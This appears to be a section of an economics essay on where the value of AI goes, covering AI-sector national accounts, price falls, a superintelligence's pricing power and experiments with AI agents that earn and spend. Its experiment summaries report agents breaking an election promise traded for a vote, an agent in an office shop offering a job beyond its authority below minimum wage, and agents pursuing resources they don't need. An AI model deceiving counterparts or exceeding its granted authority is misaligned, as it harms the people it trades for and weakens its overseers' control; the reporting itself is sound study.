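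Alaska has run a fund of this kind since 1976, financed by oil revenue. The Alaska Permanent Fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, or over $100,000 for each resident, and paid eligible residents a dividend of $1,000 that year. The state also uses the fund to pay for public services. Politicians set the dividend each year, and for most of the past decade they have set it below the amount the formula in state law would give. So even when a public fund is large, people's share of it can depend on a yearly political decision.

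A fund that people could live on would have to be far larger. Paying $10,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $3.4 trillion. A fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $85 trillion. If AI raised returns enough for the fund to pay out 20% safely, it would need $17 trillion.

Governments could instead give shares directly to individuals, who would then not depend on politicians for a dividend. But a family in trouble might sell its shares, and its children could never earn them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on how fast people may spend their assets might be necessary to prevent this. The limit would also protect people from selling to an AI system more patient than they were.

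A public fund, like any owner that spends part of its income, would hold a slowly shrinking share of all capital if other owners reinvested everything. Suppose all capital earns 20% a year and the fund pays out 4% of its value each year. The fund grows by 16% a year while the others grow by 20%, so its share halves in about 20 years. By then its annual dividend would be more than 19 times as large as at the start.

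## Where the value of AI goes at present

Before a government can tax the AI sector or buy part of it, it needs to know how much the sector produces. Official statistics don't provide this figure because they spread AI over cloud computing, software publishing, professional services and dozens of other industries. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates this output for the United States by treating all the country's data centres and AI laboratories as if they were on an island that imports electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy and exports AI services to it.

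Anton Korinek, who also argued that robot factories could do without human customers, did this study as a university professor and a fellow of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. He also works at the Anthropic Institute, an arm of the AI developer Anthropic. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

### The island's accounts for 2025

AI companies publish little about how much computing they do, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate it from electricity use. They combine projections of the power that AI data centres use with the power that each type of chip draws to estimate how many hours chips of each type ran. They multiply those hours by the lowest contract price for renting that type of chip. By this method, US spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Much of this is not an actual payment, since companies that own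 their chips pay no rent. The estimate counts the rent they would otherwise have paid, as statisticians do for people who own their homes.

The next step is to divide the computing between two uses. Some of it answers customers' requests, which engineers call inference, and the rest goes into training new models and other research. Almost no data exist on this split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume it is half and half, on the strength of anecdotal accounts. They value the services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them, based on data about AI companies' profit margins, and set the pay of the engineers who run the services at a tenth of that cost. The account for 2025 then looks like this:

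| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing used for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | −11.9 |
| Minus labour | −11.3 |
| "AI GDP" | about 251 |

That is about 0.8% of US gross domestic product, and roughly as much as US passenger airlines take in.

Chips and buildings are probably the island's largest purchase, but they do not appear in the table. When the island installs $1 billion of chips, it adds $1 billion of investment to its GDP. The chips were made off the island, so $1 billion of imports is also subtracted, and the two entries cancel out. The chips affect AI GDP only later, through the computing they do. GDP is also a gross measure, so nothing is subtracted for chips that wear out or become obsolete. The island's income after replacing its old chips would be less than $251 billion, perhaps much less.

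Training is the island's other form of investment. Korinek and McKelvey treat a trained model as capital, much as national accounts have treated research and development since the 2008 revision of the international rules. So 40% of what the island produces stays there. People benefit from that 40% only if the new models later provide them with better or cheaper services.

The assumed half-and-half split of computing has little effect on total AI GDP but a large effect on how much people receive. Under the same formulas, raising customers' share from 30% to 70% would increase AI GDP by about 15%, from $233 billion to $268 billion. Sales, the part that reaches people, would more than double, from $99 billion to $230 billion.

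The $164 billion is also an estimate of what the services are worth, not what customers paid. It includes free use of chatbots, which Korinek and McKelvey count because it takes computing power like any other use. If a fifth of the services were free, customers paid about $132 billion. The table's costs include data-centre staff and engineers who run services, but leave out the researchers who develop the models.

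### Whether the AI sector buys more than it sells

The island sold $164 billion of services in 2025 and spent $23 billion on power and labour, which left $141 billion before counting chips and buildings. If chips and buildings cost more than that, the island bought more from people than it sold to them.

The study's figures allow a rough test of whether the island ran a trade deficit. The island used $90 billion of computing in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, so the additional machines would have rented for about $129 billion a year. The island ran a deficit if these machines and their buildings cost more than about 13 months' rent. They very probably did, since a machine that earned back its price in 13 months would be an extraordinary investment. If they cost two years' rent, the island spent about $257 billion on them and bought $116 billion more from people than it sold.

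Official investment figures also suggest a deficit. US businesses invested $627 billion in information processing equipment in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). That total includes equipment unrelated to AI, such as office laptops, but if AI accounted for even a quarter of it, spending on AI equipment would exceed $141 billion, before counting any spending on buildings. Annualised spending on information processing equipment rose by $168 billion, from $517 billion at the end of 2024 to $685 billion a year later.

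AI developers on their own also seem to spend more than they earn. If they had rented all their computing at the study's prices, they would have paid $219 billion for it and another $11 billion to their service engineers, against sales of $164 billion. That is a loss of about $66 billion before researchers' pay. They could make a profit by training fewer models, but only until a competitor's newer model took their customers.

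The AI sector pays out more than its customers pay in, so others must supply the difference, and by the payments identity they get claims in return. Investors buy shares in AI companies and lend them money. Large technology companies also put in profits from their other businesses, which gives their shareholders a bigger stake in AI. At present, then, people seem to be gaining claims on the AI sector, the reverse of the invented example in which the sector sold 100 and bought 60, and the machines gained 40 in claims on people.

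The AI sector pays its human suppliers more than it collects from its human customers, which is the reverse of money disappearing into machines. In real terms the position is less comfortable, because people are providing more chips, concrete, electricity and work than they get back in services, and accepting shares and loans for the rest. This is normal for a young industry. A railway company also uses a lot of steel before it carries any passengers. But the bargain depends on the shares and loans being sound. If they became worthless, the electricians who wired the data centres would keep their wages, while the pension funds that paid for the work would get nothing back.

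These sums combine figures that cover different things. Korinek and McKelvey cover computing in the United States, whoever uses it, so a French firm that relies on an American data centre is one of the island's customers. An AI company's published revenue would cover its sales worldwide, including services run from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Economic Analysis counts equipment purchases by every US business, for any purpose. None of these differences seems large enough to turn a $116 billion deficit into a surplus, but a lower cost of equipment could.

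Adding up the revenues of AI companies would be worse, because it would count the same money more than once. Suppose a developer collects $100 from customers and pays $60 of it to a cloud company for computing. Their combined revenue is $160, but only $100 came from outside the sector. Money can also circulate among AI firms without any outside customer. If the cloud company buys $10 billion of the developer's shares, and the developer spends that money renting the cloud company's machines, the cloud company reports $10 billion in revenue. The island's account avoids both problems because payments between firms on the island cancel out.

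A chipmaker is different, because in this account chips come from the human economy. If a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares and the developer spends the money on its chips, the chipmaker has in effect traded chips for shares. The payment is real, and so are the chips, but no outside investor or customer has judged them worth $10 billion. An AI sector that financed much of its growth this way would look healthier than it was.

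The building boom continued in 2026. Business investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, or about 8% in three months, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Statisticians raised that headline's first estimate of economic growth to 4.3% a month later, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. Imports of computer chips and other AI-related goods surged, Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. The AI sector's payments therefore return to people, but some of those people are outside the US, in the countries that make chips.

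Investment in housing fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the same quarter. Rainey writes that data centres squeezed out home building, which would be a small example of the competition for real resources that osmarks had in mind. Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates instead. Both may be right, because borrowing to build data centres can push up interest rates, including mortgage rates, as Korinek and McKelvey expect AI investment to do. But housing investment had already fallen in five of the six previous quarters, and a single quarter's decline is weak evidence that machines are taking resources from people.

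### What machines absorb in the national accounts

The sector discussed so far produces less than 1% of US output, but Korinek's concept of absorption also applies to the whole economy. In slides from 2019, he sorted US spending for the second quarter of 2018 into human absorption (household consumption), machine absorption (private investment) and shared absorption (government spending).

The Bureau of Economic Analysis provides the figures for a similar calculation for 2025. Households consumed about $20.96 trillion, private investment was $5.46 trillion, governments spent $5.27 trillion, and GDP was $30.77 trillion:

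| Share of US GDP | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | 68% | 68% |
| Private investment | 18% | 18% |
| Government | 17% | 17% |
| Exports minus imports | −3% | −3% |

The first three shares add up to more than 100% because Americans buy more from abroad than they sell.

So the share of output going into machines did not grow in seven years, despite the AI boom. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' annual series *Shares of gross domestic product*, private investment fell from a recent peak of 18.6% of GDP in 2022 to 17.7% in 2025. So far, AI has shifted investment towards computers more than it has raised investment's share of output. During 2025, information processing equipment accounted for about 85% of the growth in all equipment spending, while spending on homes and business structures fell slightly.

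Counting all private investment as machine absorption overstates the machine share, because private investment includes $1.19 trillion of spending on homes. If homes count as human absorption, the human share rises to 72% and the machine share falls to 14%. Much of the remaining investment, such as hospital scanners and delivery vans, also serves people fairly directly.

Korinek warns of an error in the other direction, which he calls severe. Statisticians count the electricity a data centre buys as a cost of producing something else rather than as final spending, so it does not appear as machine absorption. This omission is still small for AI, since the electricity and labour in the island's account came to $23 billion in 2025, less than 0.1% of GDP. It would become serious in an economy where machines bought most of the electricity.

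Most of the output that goes into machines only replaces what has worn out. Korinek put this replacement at 16% of US national product in 2018, and the figure for 2025 is also about 16%. Both figures include wear on houses, roads and other public property.

In an earlier set of slides, Korinek predicted that the things machines need would become cheaper relative to the things people need, because making them takes less human labour. Economic growth would then look faster when measured using the prices of what machines need than the prices of what people need. Figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis fit this prediction fairly well. In 2025, information processing equipment of a given quality cost about 1% less than in 2017, and software about 12% less, while prices across the whole economy had risen by 29%. But the price of the equipment rose about 3% during 2025. If the rush to buy chips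 continues, the things machines need may stop getting relatively cheaper.

### Value that returns without a payment

Most of the value may be returning through falling prices, which don't show up in payments to suppliers and investors. Korinek and McKelvey measure the fall using weekly prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can choose among many companies' models. They sort the models into tiers by their scores on standard tests and follow the price of the cheapest model in each tier. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the price per token at a given level of performance fell by about 97% a year. Models also came to write longer answers, using 2.2 times as many tokens each year as the year before. Allowing for this, the price of a given amount of AI work fell by 94% a year.

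A firm that spent $1,000 on AI services in 2024 could buy equivalent services for about $60 in 2025. Customers bought far more instead of saving the difference. In 2025 the value of AI services rose to 2.4 times its 2024 level, and their quality-adjusted quantity rose to about 39 times. Some of the improvement came from better chips, but *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) identifies better algorithms as the largest cause.

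AI GDP grew by about 145% in dollars in 2025, and by more than 2,600% after adjusting for falling prices. Korinek and McKelvey compare the AI sector to a country whose export prices collapse as it produces more, a case that the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth" in 1958. If a coffee-growing country doubles its harvest and the world price falls by two thirds, the country earns a third less than before, and its customers get the benefit.

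The comparison explains why so much AI output adds so little to GDP. But Bhagwati's country ends up poorer, whereas the AI sector's income more than doubled. The prices it paid for electricity and labour were fairly stable, so it could buy much more from people than the year before. The AI sector and its buyers both gained, and the buyers probably gained more.

How much more is hard to determine, because the growth figures don't directly measure value. At 2023 prices, the study puts AI GDP for 2025 at $31.2 trillion, more than the entire US economy produced that year, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. People who now ask a chatbot to reword a text message would not do so if each answer cost $5. The blog Conversable Economist similarly suggests that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some level and much less beyond it. The self-published note *Measuring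 the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It* recommends reading the growth rates as signs of what the sector could produce rather than of how much better off people are.

Korinek and McKelvey largely agree. They acknowledge that test scores are an uncertain guide to usefulness, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. Their method also assumes that developers' profit margins stayed about the same, which they can't verify. They calculate that US growth in 2025 would have been 4 percentage points higher if all the improvement had passed straight into final goods. This is an upper limit, and it is nearly twice the official growth figure of 2.1%. They think the true effect on living standards has been modest so far.

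### Who gets the gain from cheaper AI

Consumer surplus, such as the shipbuilder's gain on the cheap hull design, is the natural measure of this return. It matters especially for AI because many people use chatbots for free, and that use does not appear in sales figures. Korinek and McKelvey think consumer surplus from AI is probably much larger than recorded revenue, as it is for many digital services, but they do not estimate it.

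The prices of AI services allow a rough estimate of how much buyers gained between 2024 and 2025. Buyers received $68 billion of AI services in 2024. The same services would have cost them about $4 billion a year later, so they gained at least $64 billion, even if they had no use for any more. Valuing everything they used in 2025 at 2024 prices gives a gain of about $2.5 trillion, which is far too high, since most of the extra use happened only because AI was cheap.

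Estimating a figure between the two requires an assumption about how buyers respond to prices. If lower prices explain all the growth in use, each 1% cut in price raised purchases by about 1.3%, and the gain comes to roughly $300 billion, or about 1% of US GDP. However, this calculation leaves out the growth that came from people learning what AI could do, and it relies on the doubtful link between test scores and usefulness. Perhaps we can conclude only that buyers gained at least tens of billions of dollars a year and may well have gained more than they paid.

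When an insurance company buys AI for a sixteenth of the old price, the company benefits first. Households benefit if competition makes the company cut its premiums, or if they own its shares. Customers who always use the newest model get a better model for the same money instead of a lower bill, because the 94% price drop applies to models of a fixed quality.

Earlier technologies suggest that buyers eventually get nearly all the value of an innovation. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2% of the gains from new technology in the second half of the 20th century. The rest went to other people, mostly through lower prices. An inventor may charge a high price at first, but then rivals copy the idea or find another way to do the same thing, and the price falls towards the cost of production.

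Something similar is happening with AI models, only faster. The OpenRouter prices show newer and smaller models repeatedly matching the performance of older and larger ones at a fraction of the price, so a developer has little time to profit from a lead. On the figures above, developers together are losing money, because they spend more on computing than they earn from services. These losses can't continue forever, and investors presumably expect them to end. If some developers fail and the survivors raise their prices, part of the buyers' present gain will turn out to have been a subsidy from investors.

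### Why a superintelligence might keep more

The 94% fall in prices depends on competition between sellers. Suppose an AI system can do a job for $1 that a person does for $50. If many sellers compete, the price falls to about $1 and the buyer saves about $49. A single seller could charge $49, leaving the buyer a saving of only $1. If one superintelligence outclassed all others, or several agreed not to undercut each other, people might get the same services as under competition but keep almost none of the benefit.

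Korinek and McKelvey expect a change of this kind even without a monopoly. At present, AI companies compete mainly with last year's models. Once AI can do most human work, they think, its services may instead be priced against what people earn for the same job, and those prices could stop falling or even rise. AI output would then show up much more clearly in GDP. Measured GDP would rise because sellers had begun to keep more of the gain, but the rise might be mistaken for proof that AI had finally started to benefit people.

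Nordhaus's 2% also comes from a world in which ideas spread to competitors as engineers change jobs, patents expire, and companies take each other's products apart. A superintelligence could keep its methods secret, and they might be too complicated for anyone else to copy. The people who benefited from earlier innovations also had wages to spend. Korinek and McKelvey point out that better chips and free internet services needed people's labour or attention to be worth anything, which tied the gains to human activity. The gains from a technology that replaces labour are not tied to human activity in this way.

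Cheap AI services are also a poor substitute for things that AI can't make cheaper. Free legal advice, medical advice and tutoring for his children would save the tenant farmer from losing his field to solar panels only if they cut his other costs by as much as his rent had risen. If everything digital were free, people who spend most of their income on food and housing would still have most of their expenses.

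Today's figures also depend on the AI sector's owners wanting to make money, which leads them to put about half of its computing (if the guess is right) into services for people. A system acting on its own behalf might put nearly all of it into improving itself. If the island in Korinek and McKelvey's account had kept 99% of its computing for itself in 2025, its sales to people would have been about $3 billion instead of $164 billion, but its AI GDP would still have been about $208 billion, only 17% below their estimate.

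## Experiments with AI agents that earn and spend

Researchers have given today's AI agents budgets and recorded how they used them, though nobody can observe how a superintelligence would divide its budget between itself and people. These experiments bear on whether AI systems act on their own account and whether they prefer dealing with other machines over people, two conditions for a one-way flow.

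Economists who study agents often rule out the first condition by definition. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues treat an agent as software that pursues the goals of a principal, the person or firm that deploys it. They point out that people want an agent only for what it gets them, since nobody enjoys watching software compile a price list for gas grills. They explicitly leave superintelligence out of their analysis.

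### Agents that need energy to keep running

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave agents something closer to their own accounts. They put six copies of a language model in a simulated world for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy and used 3 a day to keep running, plus 0.08 each time it used the model. An agent was permanently removed when its energy reached zero, so one that did nothing would last until the 13th day.

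The agents can create new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles from a public Google collection. Three are available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and a program checks the answers. Agents can also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy, but nobody tells them to trade, lend or keep promises.

Zhang and Shang ran 24 of these worlds, half with GPT models and half with DeepSeek models. They don't name the versions, so it is hard to judge how capable the agents were. In six worlds, the winner of each election decided who got the puzzles. In another six, the winner had only a title, and the computer assigned the puzzles at random. The other twelve worlds kept the powerful winner but changed one feature each:

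| Version | Worlds | Transfers of energy | Rescues | Loans | Promises of work | Votes exchanged for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner assigns the work | 6 | 52 | 16 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Winner has only a title | 6 | 34 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral words for political terms | 4 | 47 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Energy has no effect | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

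A rescue is a transfer that lets an agent pay a daily charge it could not otherwise afford. Most transfers were small. The 86 in the first two rows totaled about 135 units, an average of roughly half a day's upkeep each, and two of those twelve worlds had no transfers. In one election, a candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its vote. The candidate won, gave the puzzles to three others and later admitted breaking the promise.

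The main test compared inequality in the first two versions. For each day, Zhang and Shang averaged two Gini coefficients, one for the puzzles each agent had received so far and one for the agents' energy. Over the whole run, this measure was 0.085 higher when the winner assigned the work (0.122 for GPT and 0.047 for DeepSeek). A difference this large would arise by chance 2.5% of the time, exactly the limit they had set in advance. Nearly all of the difference came from energy. Winners also gave themselves far more of the work. But letting them assign it had benefits too, since fewer days passed without anyone assigning the puzzles and the longest period an agent went without work was shorter.

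The economic behaviour depended partly on the setup. The designers built in the need for energy, the shortage of work, the elections and the means of making transfers. The standard instructions also told agents to survive, though deleting that instruction made little difference. Making energy useless, so that agents could no longer run out, reduced transfers from 41 in the matching worlds to one. The agents still campaigned for puzzles whose reward was now useless to them. This weakly suggests that a system might keep acquiring a resource it doesn't need, but the language models were also trained on text about elections and may have been imitating it.

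Zhang and Shang also ran one world without any puzzles, in which an elected leader chose supplies for everyone. The agents sent 83 messages but transferred no energy. Zhang and Shang conclude that communication, elections and a way to pay were not enough to produce exchange without work. However, all six agents stopped because they reached a separate limit on using the model. They still had energy left, so they may have had no reason to ask each other for more.

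The agents owned nothing outside the simulation. Their energy was an entry in its accounts, no customer bought their solutions, and when an agent ran out, the researchers simply stopped calling the model. The agents didn't accumulate much inside the simulation either. In the first twelve worlds, they started with 2,736 units from the designers and earned another 944 by solving 62 puzzles, and the average agent lasted 11 days. The experiment shows that agents will trade when their continued operation depends on it, but not whether they prefer to trade with machines, because they had no other partners.

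### Agents that work for people

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an AI agent that sold goods to human customers. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety firm Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Its instructions stated that it owned the shop, that its task was to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

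The agent only played the role of owner, since the law treats an AI system as property. The experimenters provided the opening balance, and Andon Labs supplied the goods and filled the fridge. The agent lost money. It didn't accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave discounts to people who asked. The value it lost went to its human customers through lower prices.

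Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, says that newer models and better tools largely eliminated the loss-making weeks. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The business grew to three cities. But the agent could not pay suppliers itself, so a human had to approve every purchase. It also tried to spend money on human labour. When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to do so and the wage was below California's minimum.

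Anthropic also appointed a second agent as the shop's chief executive. It rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. They sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until staff changed the agents' instructions. The chats don't show that the agents preferred a machine's company, because neither was choosing between a machine and a person, and the chats had nothing to do with buying or selling.

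In a later test, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. Once the market opened in December 2025, the agents could not consult the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods and received whatever money was left. One employee had told her agent to buy itself something for under $5, so it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and bought them. The agent used her money for the purchase, and the money went to a colleague.

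Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which no goods changed hands, and in two of them it gave some employees a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, a large difference when the median price was $12. The employees didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06.

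This result supports Millidge's worry that people would charge AI systems too little because they didn't understand what the systems could earn. If people can't detect the gap between two models from the same company, they would hardly notice how much a superintelligence was gaining from them in a trade that seemed fair. In the experiment, though, the gains went to other employees.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a larger market that Microsoft simulated, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Agents represented both sides, and the customers, businesses and money were all imaginary. A customer's agent looked for a restaurant or contractor that met every requirement at the lowest price. If a meal usually costs $20, the experiment values it at $40 to the customer, so a customer whose agent finds it for $18 gains $22. If the restaurant lacks the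 outdoor seating the customer asked for, the meal is worth nothing and the customer loses $18.

The best agents came close to the highest possible total gain when a perfect search gave them the three most suitable businesses. With an ordinary search, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the gains of customers represented by Claude Sonnet 4 by 65%, and of those represented by GPT-4o by 4%. Agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never took the third. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

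Agents that habitually take the first offer could shut people out of a market even without preferring machines. A human caterer who replied after an hour would lose every order to rivals whose agents replied in a second. She could avoid this by using an agent herself, and she would still own the proceeds. Bansal and colleagues suggest extending their market so that a human designer could compete directly with an AI designer. If the two offered equally good work at the same price and speed, the market could show whether agents favour machines.

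### How open an agent economy is

A mistake in the office shop cost somebody real money, whereas nothing in Zhang and Shang's worlds could affect anyone outside them. Tomašev and colleagues call this difference permeability, meaning how much an agent economy and the human economy can affect each other. In the most permeable case, agents take part in the human economy, while a completely sealed agent economy would be useless to people.

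The choice of currency is one way to control how permeable the boundary is between an agent economy and the human one. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a currency that only agents use. The first assistant later spends this currency on something its user cares about more. The rules for exchanging the agents' currency for ordinary money determine how easily problems in the agent economy can spread to the human one. For example, human supervisors might have to approve exchanges.

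Designers can also limit what agents may do, but they have to set the limits in advance because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reacts. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading apparently caused a sudden fall in share prices. They also warn that no single company or government controls permeability, which depends partly on what share of business passes through agents.

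Their main concern is that a crisis among agents could spread to people. But the risk of value flowing only one way depends more on what can cross the boundary in each direction than on how open it is overall. The worst case would be a boundary that let agents buy farmland and electricity from people while keeping everything they produced among themselves. One way to protect the "reservation" that Korinek and Stiglitz propose would be exchange rules that let agents buy computing time but not land.

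### Payments between agents

The best public record of agents' payments comes from x402, a payment system that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in 2025. When an agent requests data from a website, the site replies with a price, and the agent pays in digital dollars without waiting for a person's approval. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 165 million x402 payments by September 2026, worth over $50 million, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). About 87% of those on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, were for 10 cents or less, and the largest category was payment for the use of AI models, which goes to the companies that run them.

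These totals probably overstate real commerce enormously. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, and sorted them by where the money went:

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Provably fictitious | 21% | 54% |
| Between linked wallets | 64% | 17% |
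| To a wallet outside any known group | 15% | 29% |

A payment is fictitious if a wallet pays itself or the money never leaves a closed group of wallets. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds. Payments between linked wallets are harder to interpret. In one case, one source gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the source. Ling and colleagues don't classify such payments as fictitious because some could be a platform's bookkeeping for real customers.

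Such payments cost their senders almost nothing because the companies that process them cover the blockchain fees. Services that receive more payments also place higher in public rankings. When the largest processor began charging on 1 January 2026, the number of payments fell sharply. Speculation also drove some payments. The first surge, in October 2025, followed the launch of a crypto token that people could obtain by making x402 payments.

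Only $187,861 demonstrably reached an advertised service from an apparently unconnected wallet. The value of real commerce lies between that and $20.3 million, the total for all payments that were not provably fictitious. Even the higher figure is only about 0.01% of the $164 billion of AI services that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for the United States in 2025. But the study covers only one payment system, so it misses anything that agents buy with their users' bank cards.

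Most wallets pay a single recipient, and recipients rarely pay anyone back, so the payments don't resemble machines trading with each other. Wallets that pay advertised services also make many more payments at some hours of the day than at others, which suggests that the demand comes from people who sleep at night.

Ling and colleagues found four groups of wallets in which machines passed about $779,000 around, and none of it left the groups. Scott Alexander had argued that nobody would have a reason to finance a loop of companies that served no one. Somebody did finance these loops, perhaps because high payment counts attract attention. But the money returned to the wallets that had supplied it, so whoever controlled those wallets still had it.
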